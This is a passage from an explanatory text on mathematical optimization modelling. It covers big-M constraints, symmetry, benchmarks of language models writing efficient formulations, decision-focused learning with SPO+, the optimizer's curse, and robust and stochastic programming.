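If z is 0, nothing can travel on the route. If z is 1, M should be large enough not to restrict x any further. Constraints that use a large constant to switch a limit on or off are called big-M constraints, and the aggregated constraint in the site example is one with M equal to 10.

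Modelers who don't know a suitable value for M may be tempted to enter a very large one. Suppose the trucks on the route can carry 800 units and using the route costs a fixed 400. To send 600 units with M at 800, z must be at least 0.75 in the relaxation, so the bound includes 300 of the fixed cost. With M at 1,000,000, z can be as low as 0.0006, and the bound includes only 0.24 of the fixed cost.

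An oversized M can also produce a wrong answer. Because solvers make rounding errors, they accept a value as whole if it is within a tolerance, typically 0.00001, of a whole number. If M is 10,000,000 and z is 0.00001, up to 100 units can travel on a route that the solver treats as closed. Such a plan breaks the 500-unit rule, but the solver reports no error.

Making M too small is at least as bad. If M is 700, the model rules out a good plan to send 750 units. To choose M correctly, the modeler has to find out how much the trucks can carry.

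### Interchangeable sites and boxes

The ten sites in the example are interchangeable, which modelers call symmetry, and this gives the solver more to search in the aggregated version. After ruling out plans that open sites 1 and 2, it still has to rule out plans that open sites 3 and 4, even though those plans cost the same.

Symmetry is much worse when a company packs items into as few identical boxes as possible. The textbook model numbers the boxes and has a zero-one variable for each pairing of an item with a box. Ten boxes with different contents can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, and the solver treats each numbering as a different solution. The modeler can remove most of these copies with an ordering rule, such as requiring each box to be at least as heavy as the next.

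Another approach leaves out the box numbers. Packing a box then becomes a path that starts at a load of zero and moves up with each item. The variables count how many boxes take each step, such as adding an item of weight 30 to a load of 40. The solver chooses how many boxes follow each path, and the company can number the boxes afterward however it likes.

### What solvers fix automatically

Solvers correct some weak formulations before and during the search. In presolve, coefficient tightening can reduce the oversized M from 1,000,000 to 800 if another constraint limits x to 800. It cannot do this if nothing in the model implies the trucks' capacity. Presolve also includes probing, in which the solver tentatively fixes a zero-one variable at 0 or 1 and works out what follows. Khosravi and Bremner point out that such methods generally shrink a linear program only by a constant factor, so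 they cannot make an exponentially large formulation compact.

Cutting planes can tighten the aggregated relaxation in the site example. That relaxation supplies all of customer 1's orders from site 1 while opening only a tenth of the site. The share x_11 must be 0 if site 1 is closed and can't exceed 1 if it is open, so the solver can derive the constraint x_11 ≤ y_1. The fractional solution violates ten constraints of this kind, one for each customer's own site. Adding those ten raises the bound from 10 to 37, so the other 90 are unnecessary.

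Cutting planes can be powerful even without a computer. Vielma (2016), in *Advanced Mixed Integer Programming (MIP) Formulation Techniques*, recalls that in 1954 Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson needed only four rounds of cutting planes to find, by hand, the shortest of about 10^60 possible tours of 49 cities.

Solvers also search for symmetries, which are ways to swap variables that leave the list of coefficients unchanged, and use them to skip branches that repeat ones already examined.

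*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared equivalent formulations using Gurobi 10 with its default settings, which include all these repairs. Any large differences that remain are therefore ones the solver did not fix. Each row below covers 100 large test cases, each with a ten-minute limit, and the averages are geometric means.

| Problem | Formulation | Average seconds | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
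| Shortest tour of 100 cities | Position of each city in the tour (1960) | 95.1 | 62 |
| | One flow of packages (1978) | 8.3 | 100 |
| | Many flows, tightest known relaxation (2018) | 600 | 0 |
| Packing 200 items | Numbered boxes (1960) | 351.8 | 28 |
| | Paths through box loads (1999) | 5.0 | 100 |
| | Compressed paths (2016) | 1.4 | 100 |
| Opening up to 300 sites for 600 customers | Aggregated (1965) | 87.3 | 96 |
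| | Disaggregated (1989) | 113.4 | 95 |

For packing, the solver's own handling of symmetry was far less effective than a better choice of variables. Another model kept the numbered boxes but added constraints to break the symmetry and limit the objective. It averaged 95 seconds and solved 42 cases, which was still much worse than the path models.

A tour model has to prevent the solver from returning several separate loops. The 1960 version gives each city a position and uses big-M constraints to make the positions rise along the tour. In the 1978 version, a truck sets out with one package for every other city and drops one at each stop, so a separate loop would get no packages. This version was about 11 times faster than the 1960 one. The 2018 version has the tightest relaxation known, but it solved nothing within the time limit. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to its size, because a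 heavily extended formulation can overwhelm the solver.

The disaggregated version was also slower than the aggregated one at all three sizes they tested. Their problem differs somewhat from the ten-site example because their sites had limited capacities, but the example still suggests a likely reason. With 300 sites and 600 customers there are 180,000 site-customer pairs, and a solver that can derive the few constraints it needs gains little from including all of them in every relaxation.

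Advice about strong formulations can become outdated as solvers improve. Yuan and colleagues note that constraints that modelers once added to strengthen a model or break its symmetry can now interfere with presolve, cuts and heuristics. Vielma considers a strong relaxation a good but imperfect sign that a formulation will solve quickly, and observes that it is often easy to build several versions and test them.

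### Whether language models choose efficient formulations

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, tested whether language models make these choices well. They collected 50 expert modeling techniques, such as tightening a big-M constant or ordering identical objects, and used them to build EfficientOpt, a benchmark of 561 tasks. Each task has two reference programs that solve the same problem on the same data, one using a conventional formulation and the other an expert technique that suits the task. The language models received the problem and a description of the data, but not the reference programs or the name of the technique.

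The 11 models differed widely in how often they got the right answer, so Li and colleagues compared speed only on correctly solved tasks. On average, the models' programs took 0.46 to 0.66 times as much solver time as the ordinary references and 1.5 to 2.0 times as much as the expert ones. For every model, most correct programs were slower than the expert's.

One of the largest gaps came from a task about moving departments to different cities, where the cost of communication depends on where each pair of departments ends up. GPT-5.5 used a zero-one variable for every combination of two departments and two cities, with constraints that force the variable to 1 if both departments are in those cities. But the relaxation can split each department equally between two cities, which allows all these variables to be 0 and removes the communication cost. The expert's constraints make the variables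 for each pair of departments add up to 1, so the relaxation has to include the cost of communication between some pair of cities. The expert also let these variables take fractional values, which cut the number of zero-one variables from 5,472 to 288. GPT-5.5's program returned the same optimal value but took about 178 times as long to solve.

Most of the other gaps were much smaller. The median solving time was between 23 and 36 seconds, depending on the language model, but the slowest tenth of each model's programs used 68% to 76% of its total solver time. On a task designed for symmetry breaking, GPT-5.5's program ran for 4,071 seconds and the expert's for 16. A company that solves a small optimization model once a week might never notice an inefficient formulation, but one unlucky choice on a large model could add an hour of solving time.

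Counting variables and constraints would not have identified the slow formulations. In 735 cases, a language model's correct formulation was smaller than the expert's by at least one measure of size and no larger by the others, but in 449 of these cases it took longer to solve than the expert's.

Solver time can exaggerate the expert's advantage because it leaves out the time to prepare the model. On a task about mixing production technologies, GPT-5.5's program used 236 times as much solver time as the expert's. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both modeled the production quantities directly, while the expert worked with a price for labor. With preparation time included, Gemini's program took 16.18 seconds and the expert's took 16.27. Across the benchmark, including preparation time changed which program was faster in 8.6% of comparisons.

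Li and colleagues also had a language model judge which techniques the programs used. It found the intended technique, or an equivalent, in 82% of programs for the big-M tasks and 55% of those for the symmetry tasks. It found none in the 462 programs for tasks designed to be split into parts and solved separately, although most of those programs gave the right answer. The prompt left little room for splitting the problem because it asked for a function that returned a single model.

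The benchmark probably favors the experts, because every task suits a technique they knew to use. Stronger language models have also been released since. The results show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee an efficient formulation, but they are a poor guide to how large the gap between experts and language models will remain.

### Searching for faster formulations

Choosing a formulation is easier to automate than elicitation, because a program can time a model and check its answers without asking the client. FormuEvo, built by Yuan and colleagues, uses a language model to write eight versions of a formulation and runs each on 100 small test cases. In a separate call, the language model reads the solver's statistics and suggests why a version is slow, for example because its relaxation is weak. The system then combines or modifies the best versions, and repeats this for five rounds.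 A search for a better tour model cost about $2.

The tour model it found keeps the single flow of packages and adds constraints against small loops. These rule out every loop of two cities, every loop of three that includes the starting city, and other loops of three or four cities among close neighbors, where such loops are most likely to form. With this model, the 100-city cases took 3.9 seconds to solve on average, about half as long as with the best existing version. When Yuan and colleagues removed the diagnosis of solver statistics, the average rose to 6.5 seconds.

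On large cases of the five classic problems, the gains over the best competitor ranged from 1.1 to 2.1 times. The gain was about 3.2 times for neural network verification, which looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a network give a wrong answer. The paper's headline figure of 5.5 times comes from a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad puzzle with only four large test cases. The gains on the classic problems may have been smaller because experts had already spent decades improving those models.

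FormuEvo accepts a formulation if it gives the known optimal values on the test cases. Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP*, use a similar check for a system that adds constraints to an existing model. Each new set of constraints must keep the stored best plans feasible and exclude at least one fractional solution. Their system reached a target solution quality up to 5.5 times faster, and on four problems it matched or beat published expert constraints. Yazdani and colleagues state that they select the constraints by testing and do not prove them valid.

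Such a test can mislead, as the ten sites show. Because the sites are identical, a system could speed up the search by letting the company open site 2 only if it also opens site 1, site 3 only if it also opens site 2, and so on. The best plan still costs 37, so the constraint passes every test with identical sites. If the rent at site 1 then rises from 10 to 12, the company could still pay 37 by opening another site instead. The added constraint forces it to open site 1 and pay 39, which the solver reports as optimal.

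Trying to prove that the old and new models always have the same optimum would have exposed the assumption that all sites cost the same. *FLARE* (2026) uses language models to verify reformulations by theorem proving.

Modelers sometimes give up equivalence when an exact formulation is too hard to solve. Fourer's *Identifying Good Near-Optimal Formulations for Hard Mixed-Integer Programs* (2018) recommends "cheating" a bit in such cases by restricting the problem or breaking it into parts. For instance, a delivery company might consider only the five nearest depots for each customer, after asking its dispatchers whether they ever use the others.

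## Estimating the model's numbers from data

Even an efficient formulation needs numbers before a solver can use it. The workshop can time its machine, and a company can look up the rent on a depot. Other numbers, such as next week's demand, tomorrow's electricity price or this afternoon's travel times, are unknown when the decision is due, so somebody has to predict them. In the usual approach, called predict-then-optimize, a statistical or machine learning model predicts them from features, which are facts known in advance, such as the weather or the day of the week. The solver then treats the predictions as certain.

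Analysts normally train the prediction model to keep its errors small. Perfect predictions would lead to the best decisions, but some prediction errors harm decisions far more than others.

### How a more accurate prediction can give a worse decision

Suppose a driver has to choose between two routes, using one of two forecasts.

| | Route 1 (minutes) | Route 2 (minutes) | Mean squared error | Choice | Regret (minutes) |
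|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual times | 10 | 12 | | | |
| Forecast A | 20 | 22 | 100 | Route 1 | 0 |
| Forecast B | 11.5 | 11 | about 1.6 | Route 2 | 2 |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision under the true numbers. For example, a driver uses forecast travel times to choose the faster of two routes. Forecast A is ten minutes out on both routes but ranks them correctly, so its regret is zero. Forecast B has a lower mean squared error because it is much closer on both, but it reverses their order, so the driver's trip takes two minutes longer than it had to. Forecast A would still predict the driver's arrival time poorly.

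The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Shops will take 40 of the workshop's stools, and the best plan earns 1,700. If the owner predicts 50, the solver's plan is 25 tables and 50 stools, so ten stools go unsold and the workshop earns 1,550 for the week. If the owner predicts 30, the plan is 35 tables and 30 stools, which earn 1,650. The two predictions have the same squared error, but the regret is 150 for predicting 50 and only 50 for predicting 30. Each unsold stool wastes machine time that could have earned 15 from tables, while each stool the workshop fails to make costs it only 5.

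If demand varies from week to week, an extra stool is worth making only when the chance of selling it is at least 15 in 20. The owner should therefore enter the number of stools that demand reaches in three weeks out of four. That number is usually below average demand, so even an excellent forecast of the average would be the wrong number to enter.

### Training a prediction model on regret

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging a prediction model by the decisions it leads to. They dealt with problems where the constraints are known and the unknown numbers are the costs in a linear objective. Let c be the actual costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w*(c) the plan the solver chooses when it receives the costs c. Their measure, the SPO loss, is the regret:

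```
SPO loss = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)
```

The first term is what the plan based on the predictions actually costs, and the second is what the best plan would have cost.

Most machine learning models are trained by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Gradient descent fails with the SPO loss. If forecast B's time for route 2 rises from 11 to 11.1 minutes, the driver still takes route 2 and the regret is still 2, so the gradient is zero. The regret drops to 0 only when the two predictions cross, and the gradient does not exist at that point. Any linear program has the same difficulty, because its feasible region has a finite number of corners and a small change in the costs nearly always leaves the solver at the same one.

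Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute, SPO+, in three steps. No step lowers the value, so SPO+ is never less than the regret.

1. Give every plan a score equal to its actual cost minus α times its predicted cost, where α is a positive number. The actual cost of the solver's chosen plan is its score plus α times its predicted cost. Replace its score with the highest score of any feasible plan. For a linear program, this step loses nothing if α is large enough.
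2. Set α to 2 for every past case. This is mainly a choice of scale, since multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number does not change the solver's choice.
3. One remaining term, the lowest predicted cost of any plan, prevents the formula from being convex. Replace it with the predicted cost of the plan that was actually best, which is at least as high.

The result is:

```
SPO+ = max over w of (c·w − 2ĉ·w)  +  2ĉ·w*(c)  −  c·w*(c)
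```

For the two routes, this simplifies to 2 − 2g, or 0 if that is negative, where g is the predicted time for route 2 minus the predicted time for route 1. For forecast B, g is −0.5, so SPO+ is 3. When the predictions are equal, SPO+ is 2, and it falls steadily to 0 as g rises to 1. SPO+ therefore still penalizes a forecast that makes the better route look only slightly faster, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

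To find the direction of that slope, the program solves the problem with the costs 2ĉ − c. For forecast B, these costs are 13 for route 1 and 10 for route 2, so the solver picks route 2. Route 1 was actually better, so the program lowers the prediction for route 1 and raises the one for route 2. With steps of half a minute, the predictions become 11 and 11.5, then 10.5 and 12, where SPO+ is 0. In real training, the program adjusts parameters that affect the predictions for all past cases at once. The method needs only the solver's answers, so it also works for integer programs.

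Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the prediction model, minimizing SPO+ also minimizes regret under certain conditions. The main conditions are that the actual costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. Minimizing squared error also minimizes regret in this setting, so any advantage of SPO+ has to come from limited data or from a prediction model of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) extended the theory to limited data.

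One of Elmachtoub and Grigas's examples has 20 past choices between two roads whose costs follow curves. Two straight lines trained on the SPO loss correctly predict which road is cheaper every time, although the costs they predict are far from the recorded ones. A dispatcher could use these predicted costs to choose a road but could not quote them to a customer. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the SPO loss with squared error to bring the lines closer to the recorded costs.

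### Differentiating through the solver

Another approach calculates how the solver's answer changes with the predictions. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, did this for problems whose best plan shifts smoothly as the predictions change. The best plan for a linear program doesn't shift smoothly, but adding a small curved term to the objective makes it do so.

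Suppose a dispatcher sends a share x of the trucks along route 1 and the rest along route 2. The predicted times are a and b, and the modeler adds the squares of the two shares to the predicted average time. At the best split, moving a few more trucks to either route gains nothing, which means that a + 2x = b + 2(1 − x). Solving for x gives:

```
x = 1/2 + (b − a)/4
```

If a rises by one minute, a quarter of the trucks move to route 2. Each of them actually takes two minutes longer there, so the average time rises by half a minute. Gradient descent therefore lowers a. If the predictions differ by more than two minutes, all the trucks take one route and the gradient is zero again. For a larger model, the program writes down the conditions that hold at the optimum, including which constraints are binding, and differentiates them to get a set of linear equations to solve.

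Donti and colleagues tested this on more than eight years of data from an electrical grid. An operator had to schedule generation for each of the next 24 hours, and a shortage cost 100 times as much as an equal surplus. A neural network trained on the scheduling cost predicted demand less accurately than one trained on squared error, but its schedules cost 38.6% less. They also cost 8.6% less than those of a network that gave more weight to costly errors during ordinary training. By these figures, reweighting alone cut the cost by about a third compared with training on squared error, although its results varied widely. An analyst may therefore be able to get much of the benefit by reweighting errors, without differentiating through the scheduling problem.

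In a second test, on when to charge and discharge a battery, the average improvement ranged from 2% to 102% depending on the settings, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### What the benchmarks found

Researchers call training on the quality of the resulting decisions decision-focused learning. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ten such methods with ordinary prediction on seven problems. Some of the clearest results were:

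| Problem | Ordinary prediction compared with decision-focused methods |
|---|---|
| Shortest path on a grid, prediction model of the right form | Ordinary prediction had the lowest regret, with SPO+ slightly behind |
| Same grid, prediction model of a very wrong form | Nine of the ten decision-focused methods had lower regret |
| Cheapest path across a video game map, with costs predicted from the image | All eight decision-focused methods tested had lower regret |
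| Investment portfolio with a limit on risk | SPO+ was usually slightly better, but four other methods were worse |
| Scheduling jobs when energy is cheap | SPO+ was among the best, but methods that dropped the whole-number requirement did poorly |

No method did best in every test, though SPO+ was consistently among the more reliable. On the video game maps, ordinary prediction fell further behind as the maps grew. A larger map has more squares where the model can predict wrongly, so errors of the same size are more likely to change the path.

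Elmachtoub and Grigas had found a similar pattern in their tests on the grid. Ordinary least squares did about as well as SPO+ when the true relationship was close to a straight line, but SPO+ did better as the relationship became more curved. With 5,000 past cases, a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curved relationships, roughly matched SPO+ without using any information about the routing problem. A company with plenty of data might therefore do as well with a more flexible prediction model as with SPO+.

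Training on decisions is also slow, because the program has to solve an optimization problem repeatedly for every past case. In the scheduling problem, SPO+ and three other methods took almost 100 times as long as ordinary prediction for each pass through the data. Methods that called the solver only 5% of the time and otherwise reused stored solutions were much faster. A faster solver therefore speeds up this part of the formulation work.

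Both kinds of training start from a clean table of past conditions and actual costs, so decision-focused learning does not shorten the data preparation that practitioners complain about most. But it can help a company decide what to measure next. Mandi and colleagues describe a method that collects data where the predicted costs are nearly tied, because a better prediction there could change the choice. *Decision-Focused Learning: When and Why Traditional Prediction Models Fail* (2026), which adapts standard statistical tools to decisions, also includes data collection among its examples. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) combines SPO+ with protection against uncertain data.

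### When ordinary estimation does better

Ordinary prediction's win on the first grid problem has a theoretical explanation. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) proved in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that when the prediction model has the right form, regret can fall much faster as data accumulate with ordinary estimation than with training on decisions.

In their simplest example, each unit of an activity costs x on average, where x is a feature between −1 and 1. The decision-maker can choose any level from −1 to 1, so the best choice is 1 when x is negative and −1 when x is positive. The analyst knows that the average cost is x minus a constant, but has to estimate the constant, which is actually zero, from noisy records. In simulations with up to 2,048 records, doubling the data cut regret roughly in half with ordinary estimation and by about 37% with training on decisions.

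The difference comes from how much of the data each method uses. Ordinary estimation uses the size of every recorded cost. Training on decisions chooses the cutoff in x that would have minimized the cost of past decisions, and all cutoffs between the same two neighboring records give the same result.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reached a similar conclusion for nonlinear objectives. If the model has the right form and there is enough data, ordinary estimation does better across the whole distribution of regret, with a lower average and a smaller chance of large regrets. If the form is wrong, the order reverses. This qualification comes partly from one of the inventors of SPO+, Adam Elmachtoub.

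An analyst rarely knows whether a prediction model has exactly the right form. The practical test is to train it both ways on some past cases and compare the regret on the rest. If the results are close, ordinary estimation has the advantage that people can check its predictions. Hu and colleagues point out that decision-makers can judge a forecast and use it as they see fit, which is harder with a finished plan.

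### The optimizer's curse

Prediction errors also distort the value that the solver reports for its chosen plan. Suppose a company compares ten possible depots, each of which would actually cost 100 a year. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If the company picks the depot with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 85 on average, because it belongs to the depot whose cost was underestimated most.

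Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. For options of equal true value, they calculated how much too good the chosen one looks on average, in standard deviations of the errors:

| Number of options | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The company's regret is zero, because all ten depots cost the same. But its budget will be about 15 short. And if its present depot costs 95, it may move to one estimated to cost 85 and end up paying 100.

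The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for options where a higher value is better. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose overestimate averages zero.

The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave the overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.

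Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every depot's estimate depends on the same fuel price, an error in that price raises or lowers all the estimates together and doesn't favor any one depot. Optimization models typically have a vast number of possible plans, but these plans share errors because they are built from the same numbers. The grid in the routing tests has 70 possible routes made from only 40 road segments, so the overestimate should be smaller than it would be for 70 independent options.

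Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Project A is estimated at 120 with a standard error of 20, and project B at 110 with a standard error of 10. The Bayesian formula gives A's estimate a weight of one fifth and B's one half. The adjusted values are 104 for A and 105 for B, so B is now the better choice.

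Ben-Haim asks where these prior probabilities are supposed to come from. A company that keeps its old estimates can compare them with what the projects turned out to be worth, but one facing a new kind of decision has to rely on judgment.

### Inferring objectives and limits from past decisions

Some terms in an objective, such as how much a driver dislikes a narrow street, have no recorded values to learn from. Inverse optimization assumes that people's past decisions were the best available, or close to it, and looks for an objective that would make them so.

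Suppose a driver refuses to pay a toll of 1 to save two minutes. A minute is then worth at most 0.50 to the driver. The next day the driver pays 1 to save four minutes, so a minute is worth at least 0.25. Any value between these limits fits both choices, and further choices could narrow the range.

On the third day, the driver refuses to pay 1 to save five minutes, which puts the value of a minute at no more than 0.20. No single value now fits all three days, so the analyst has to find the closest fit. Perhaps the toll road passes a school, and the driver wanted to avoid it that day as classes let out. If the model has no term for schools, the method will treat that choice as evidence that the driver cares less about time.

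In a 2014 paper, Timothy Chan and colleagues applied multi-objective inverse optimization to cancer therapy. Mandi and colleagues describe a related delivery project in which a model learned how likely each stop was to follow another in the preferred routes, and the solver then looked for the most probable complete routes. With fewer than 200 examples, decision-focused training did no better than ordinary training. Other researchers used a similar calculation to predict which flights wildlife traffickers would take.

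These models represent people's preferences or behavior, so they are human models in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. The solver still receives only numbers, but some of them describe people.

Constraint learning infers the limits instead of the objective. To keep the diet in the vitamin example from being mostly macaroni, a modeler could ask people to rate a few hundred menus, train a model to predict the ratings, and require the solver's menu to have a predicted rating above some minimum. If the prediction model is a decision tree, zero-one variables can express its rules inside an integer program. The optimizer's curse can also arise in a learned constraint, because the solver may find a menu unlike any that people rated, whose predicted rating is too high.

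Predicting a limit also complicates training. If the prediction is too generous, the plan may be impossible to carry out, and its regret then depends on what is assumed to happen next. The workshop example assumed that surplus stools go unsold. Mandi and colleagues note that nearly all the work they survey avoids this difficulty by assuming the constraints are known. Later research has begun to address it. A 2021 system called CombOptNet tries to learn the constraints of an integer program.

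Past plans are an ambiguous guide to limits. If the workshop never made more than 40 stools in 50 weeks of records, a program could infer the constraint y ≤ 40. Perhaps shops wouldn't buy more, the van holds only 40, or the owner never considered a larger number. The reason matters if the shops start buying matching sets, because the inferred constraint would still rule out the better plan with 64 stools. You can't tell from the records alone which explanation is right, but the owner or the sales clerk could probably tell you.

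## Choosing which uncertainties a plan must withstand

An optimal plan usually leaves no slack in some of the constraints. The workshop's corrected plan of 30 tables and 40 stools uses all 100 machine hours. If a table takes 2.1 hours instead of 2, the plan requires 103. If the true figure is as likely to be above 2 as below it, the workshop will run out of machine hours about half the time, even though its estimate is right on average.

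The workshop could recover by making two fewer tables. MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization* points out that in larger models there is often no obvious small fix for a failed plan, and sometimes the whole plan has to be different.

### Small errors in 90 linear programs

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured how fragile optimal plans are. They took 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems, and guessed from the look of each coefficient whether it was uncertain. They treated simple numbers such as 1 or 3/4 as exact, along with every coefficient in an equation. They treated other "ugly" numbers, such as 8.598819, as uncertain because these probably described some device or process and nobody could know their values to seven digits. They solved each problem with CPLEX, changed the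 ugly coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the original plan still satisfied the constraints.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan now broke some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side, the number that sets the limit. In six of the 13, the violation exceeded 100%. The worst violation, in a problem called PILOT4, reached 210,000%.

One constraint in PILOT4 shows how this can happen. Its right-hand side is about 23.4. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski calculated that errors of up to 0.1% could leave the plan short by about 105, or 450% of the right-hand side. In 1,000 random trials, half broke the constraint and 18% broke it by more than 150%. For a 0.1% error to reach 105, the terms on the left must total about 105,000 in absolute value. These large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving about 23.4, so a tiny percentage error in any of them can break the constraint.

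(The pair's later survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, prints 0.01% beside the 450%. The original paper has 0.1%, and the arithmetic supports it, since errors a tenth as large could cause only a tenth of the shortfall. The 210,000% therefore belongs to some other constraint.)

When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required plans to withstand any error of up to 0.1%, the objective never worsened by more than 1%. When they required plans to withstand errors of 1%, it worsened by up to 10% on some problems. But these results depend on their guess about which numbers were uncertain. An engineer who had worked on PILOT4 might have known that one number with many digits was an exact conversion factor and that a round one was a rough estimate, or that the plant could exceed some of the limits at extra cost.

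### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Robust optimization finds the best plan that stays feasible for every combination of data values in a chosen range, called the uncertainty set. If the costs are uncertain, the best plan is the one whose highest cost within the set is lowest.

Suppose a contractor needs ten parts. Each costs 10 today, and each price may rise by 2 before the contractor buys. Another supplier offers all ten for a fixed 110.

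The simplest uncertainty set is a box, which lets every number take its worst value at once. A. L. Soyster studied linear programs of this kind in 1973. With a box, the ten parts could cost 120, so the contractor takes the fixed offer. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider boxes too conservative when errors are random, because the numbers are very unlikely to all take their worst values at once.

*The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, instead proposed an uncertainty budget, in which the modeler chooses how many numbers in a constraint may reach their worst values at once. If at most three prices rise, the parts cost no more than 106 whichever three they are, so the contractor should buy them separately.

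There are 120 ways to choose three parts out of ten, and about 10^23 ways to choose 24 out of 100, so the model cannot list them all. Bertsimas and Sim avoided the list by adding a few variables. With x_i as the quantity of part i, the extra money to set aside is the smallest value of:

```
3z + Σ_i p_i
subject to   z + p_i ≥ 2 x_i     for each part i
             z ≥ 0,  p_i ≥ 0
```

With one of each part, the minimum is at z = 2 with every p_i at zero, which gives the expected 6. Lowering z by 0.1 would subtract 0.3, but each of the ten p_i would then have to rise by 0.1, adding 1 in total. The model remains a linear program, and it still works when some of the x_i must be whole numbers.

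An ellipsoidal set limits the combined size of the errors. In the usual version, the contractor sets aside a multiple of the standard deviation of the total cost. If each price has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. Allowing for two standard deviations gives a total of 106.3. In this set's worst case, all ten prices rise by 0.63. The model is no longer linear, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that it becomes a conic quadratic program, which solvers handle efficiently.

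| Uncertainty set | Highest cost of the parts | Cheaper choice in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None, today's prices | 100 | Buy separately |
| Budget of three | 106 | Buy separately |
| Ellipsoid, two standard deviations | 106.3 | Buy separately |
| Budget of six | 112 | Fixed offer |
| Box | 120 | Fixed offer |

The contractor's decision depends on the set, so whoever chooses between three and six is choosing the supplier.

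The shape of the set can matter as much as its size. The 2002 survey designs an antenna from 40 rings whose signals add up to a strong signal, close to 1, in a narrow band of directions and as little as possible elsewhere. The ordinary optimum leaks only 0.018 outside the band. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the settings of the rings, the leak grows to between 97 and 536, which makes the design useless. A design that withstands a box-shaped set of such errors leaks 0.110, and one that withstands an ellipsoid leaks 0.065. Neither figure changes much when the errors occur. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that an ellipsoid gives reliable odds only if there are strong reasons to believe the errors are random and extreme errors are rare.

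### What a budget of three guarantees

A budget of three guarantees that the contractor pays at most 106 if at most three prices rise. To say how likely the cost is to stay within 106, the modeler needs assumptions about the prices. Bertsimas and Sim assume that each price varies independently of the others, within its stated range, and symmetrically around its expected value. The price of a part expected to cost 10 must therefore be as likely to fall toward 8 as to rise toward 12.

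Under these assumptions, with n uncertain numbers and a budget of Γ, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most e^(−Γ²/2n). With ten uncertain numbers and a budget of three, that is 64%, a weak guarantee. A sharper formula in the same paper lowers it to 27%. Both bounds hold for any symmetric distribution. If every price between 8 and 12 is equally likely, the actual chance of paying more than 106 is about 5%.

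With ten parts, reducing the sharper bound to 1% requires a budget of just over eight, which is almost as conservative as the box. With 100 parts, it requires a budget of only about 24, because independent errors cancel more in a long sum. The contractor would then set aside about 49 on top of an expected bill of 1,000, compared with 200 for the box. Budgets are therefore most useful in constraints that add up many independent numbers.

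But the contractor expects prices to rise, never to fall, so the symmetry assumption fails. The chance of more than three rises then depends on how likely each rise is. If prices rise independently, that chance is 1.3% when each price has a 10% chance of rising, 12% when each has a 20% chance, and 83% when each has a 50% chance.

The prices may also not be independent. Suppose all ten parts contain the same steel, and there is a 10% chance that its price goes up and raises the price of all ten. Each part still has a 10% chance of rising in price, but the contractor now has a 10% chance of paying 120. A purchasing manager would know that the parts share the same steel, which price records from a few calm years would not reveal.

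### The farmer's three kinds of year

Stochastic programming uses probabilities directly to look for the plan with the best average result. John Birge and François Louveaux popularized an example in which a farmer has 500 acres for wheat, corn and sugar beets, and has to plant before knowing the weather. The farmer's cattle need 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn. The farmer can sell any surplus, but has to cover any shortage by buying grain at 40% above the selling price. Beets sell for $36 a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons and $10 a ton beyond it.

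| | Wheat | Corn | Beets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons per acre in a normal year | 2.5 | 3 | 20 |
| Planting cost per acre | $150 | $230 | $260 |
| Selling price per ton | $170 | $150 | $36, then $10 |

In a good year, all yields are 20% higher, and in a bad year they are 20% lower. The three kinds of year are equally likely.

The model has two stages. The farmer first makes three planting decisions, which must be the same whatever the weather, and then decides on sales and purchases after the harvest, separately for each kind of year. These later decisions are called recourse, because they let the farmer respond to what happened. There are six recourse variables in each of three scenarios, so the model has 21 variables in total, and it is still an ordinary linear program.

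*The Farmers Problem* (Vatn, 2024) calculates the profits of the main plans. The last row adds the plan a robust model would choose if its uncertainty set consisted of the same three kinds of year.

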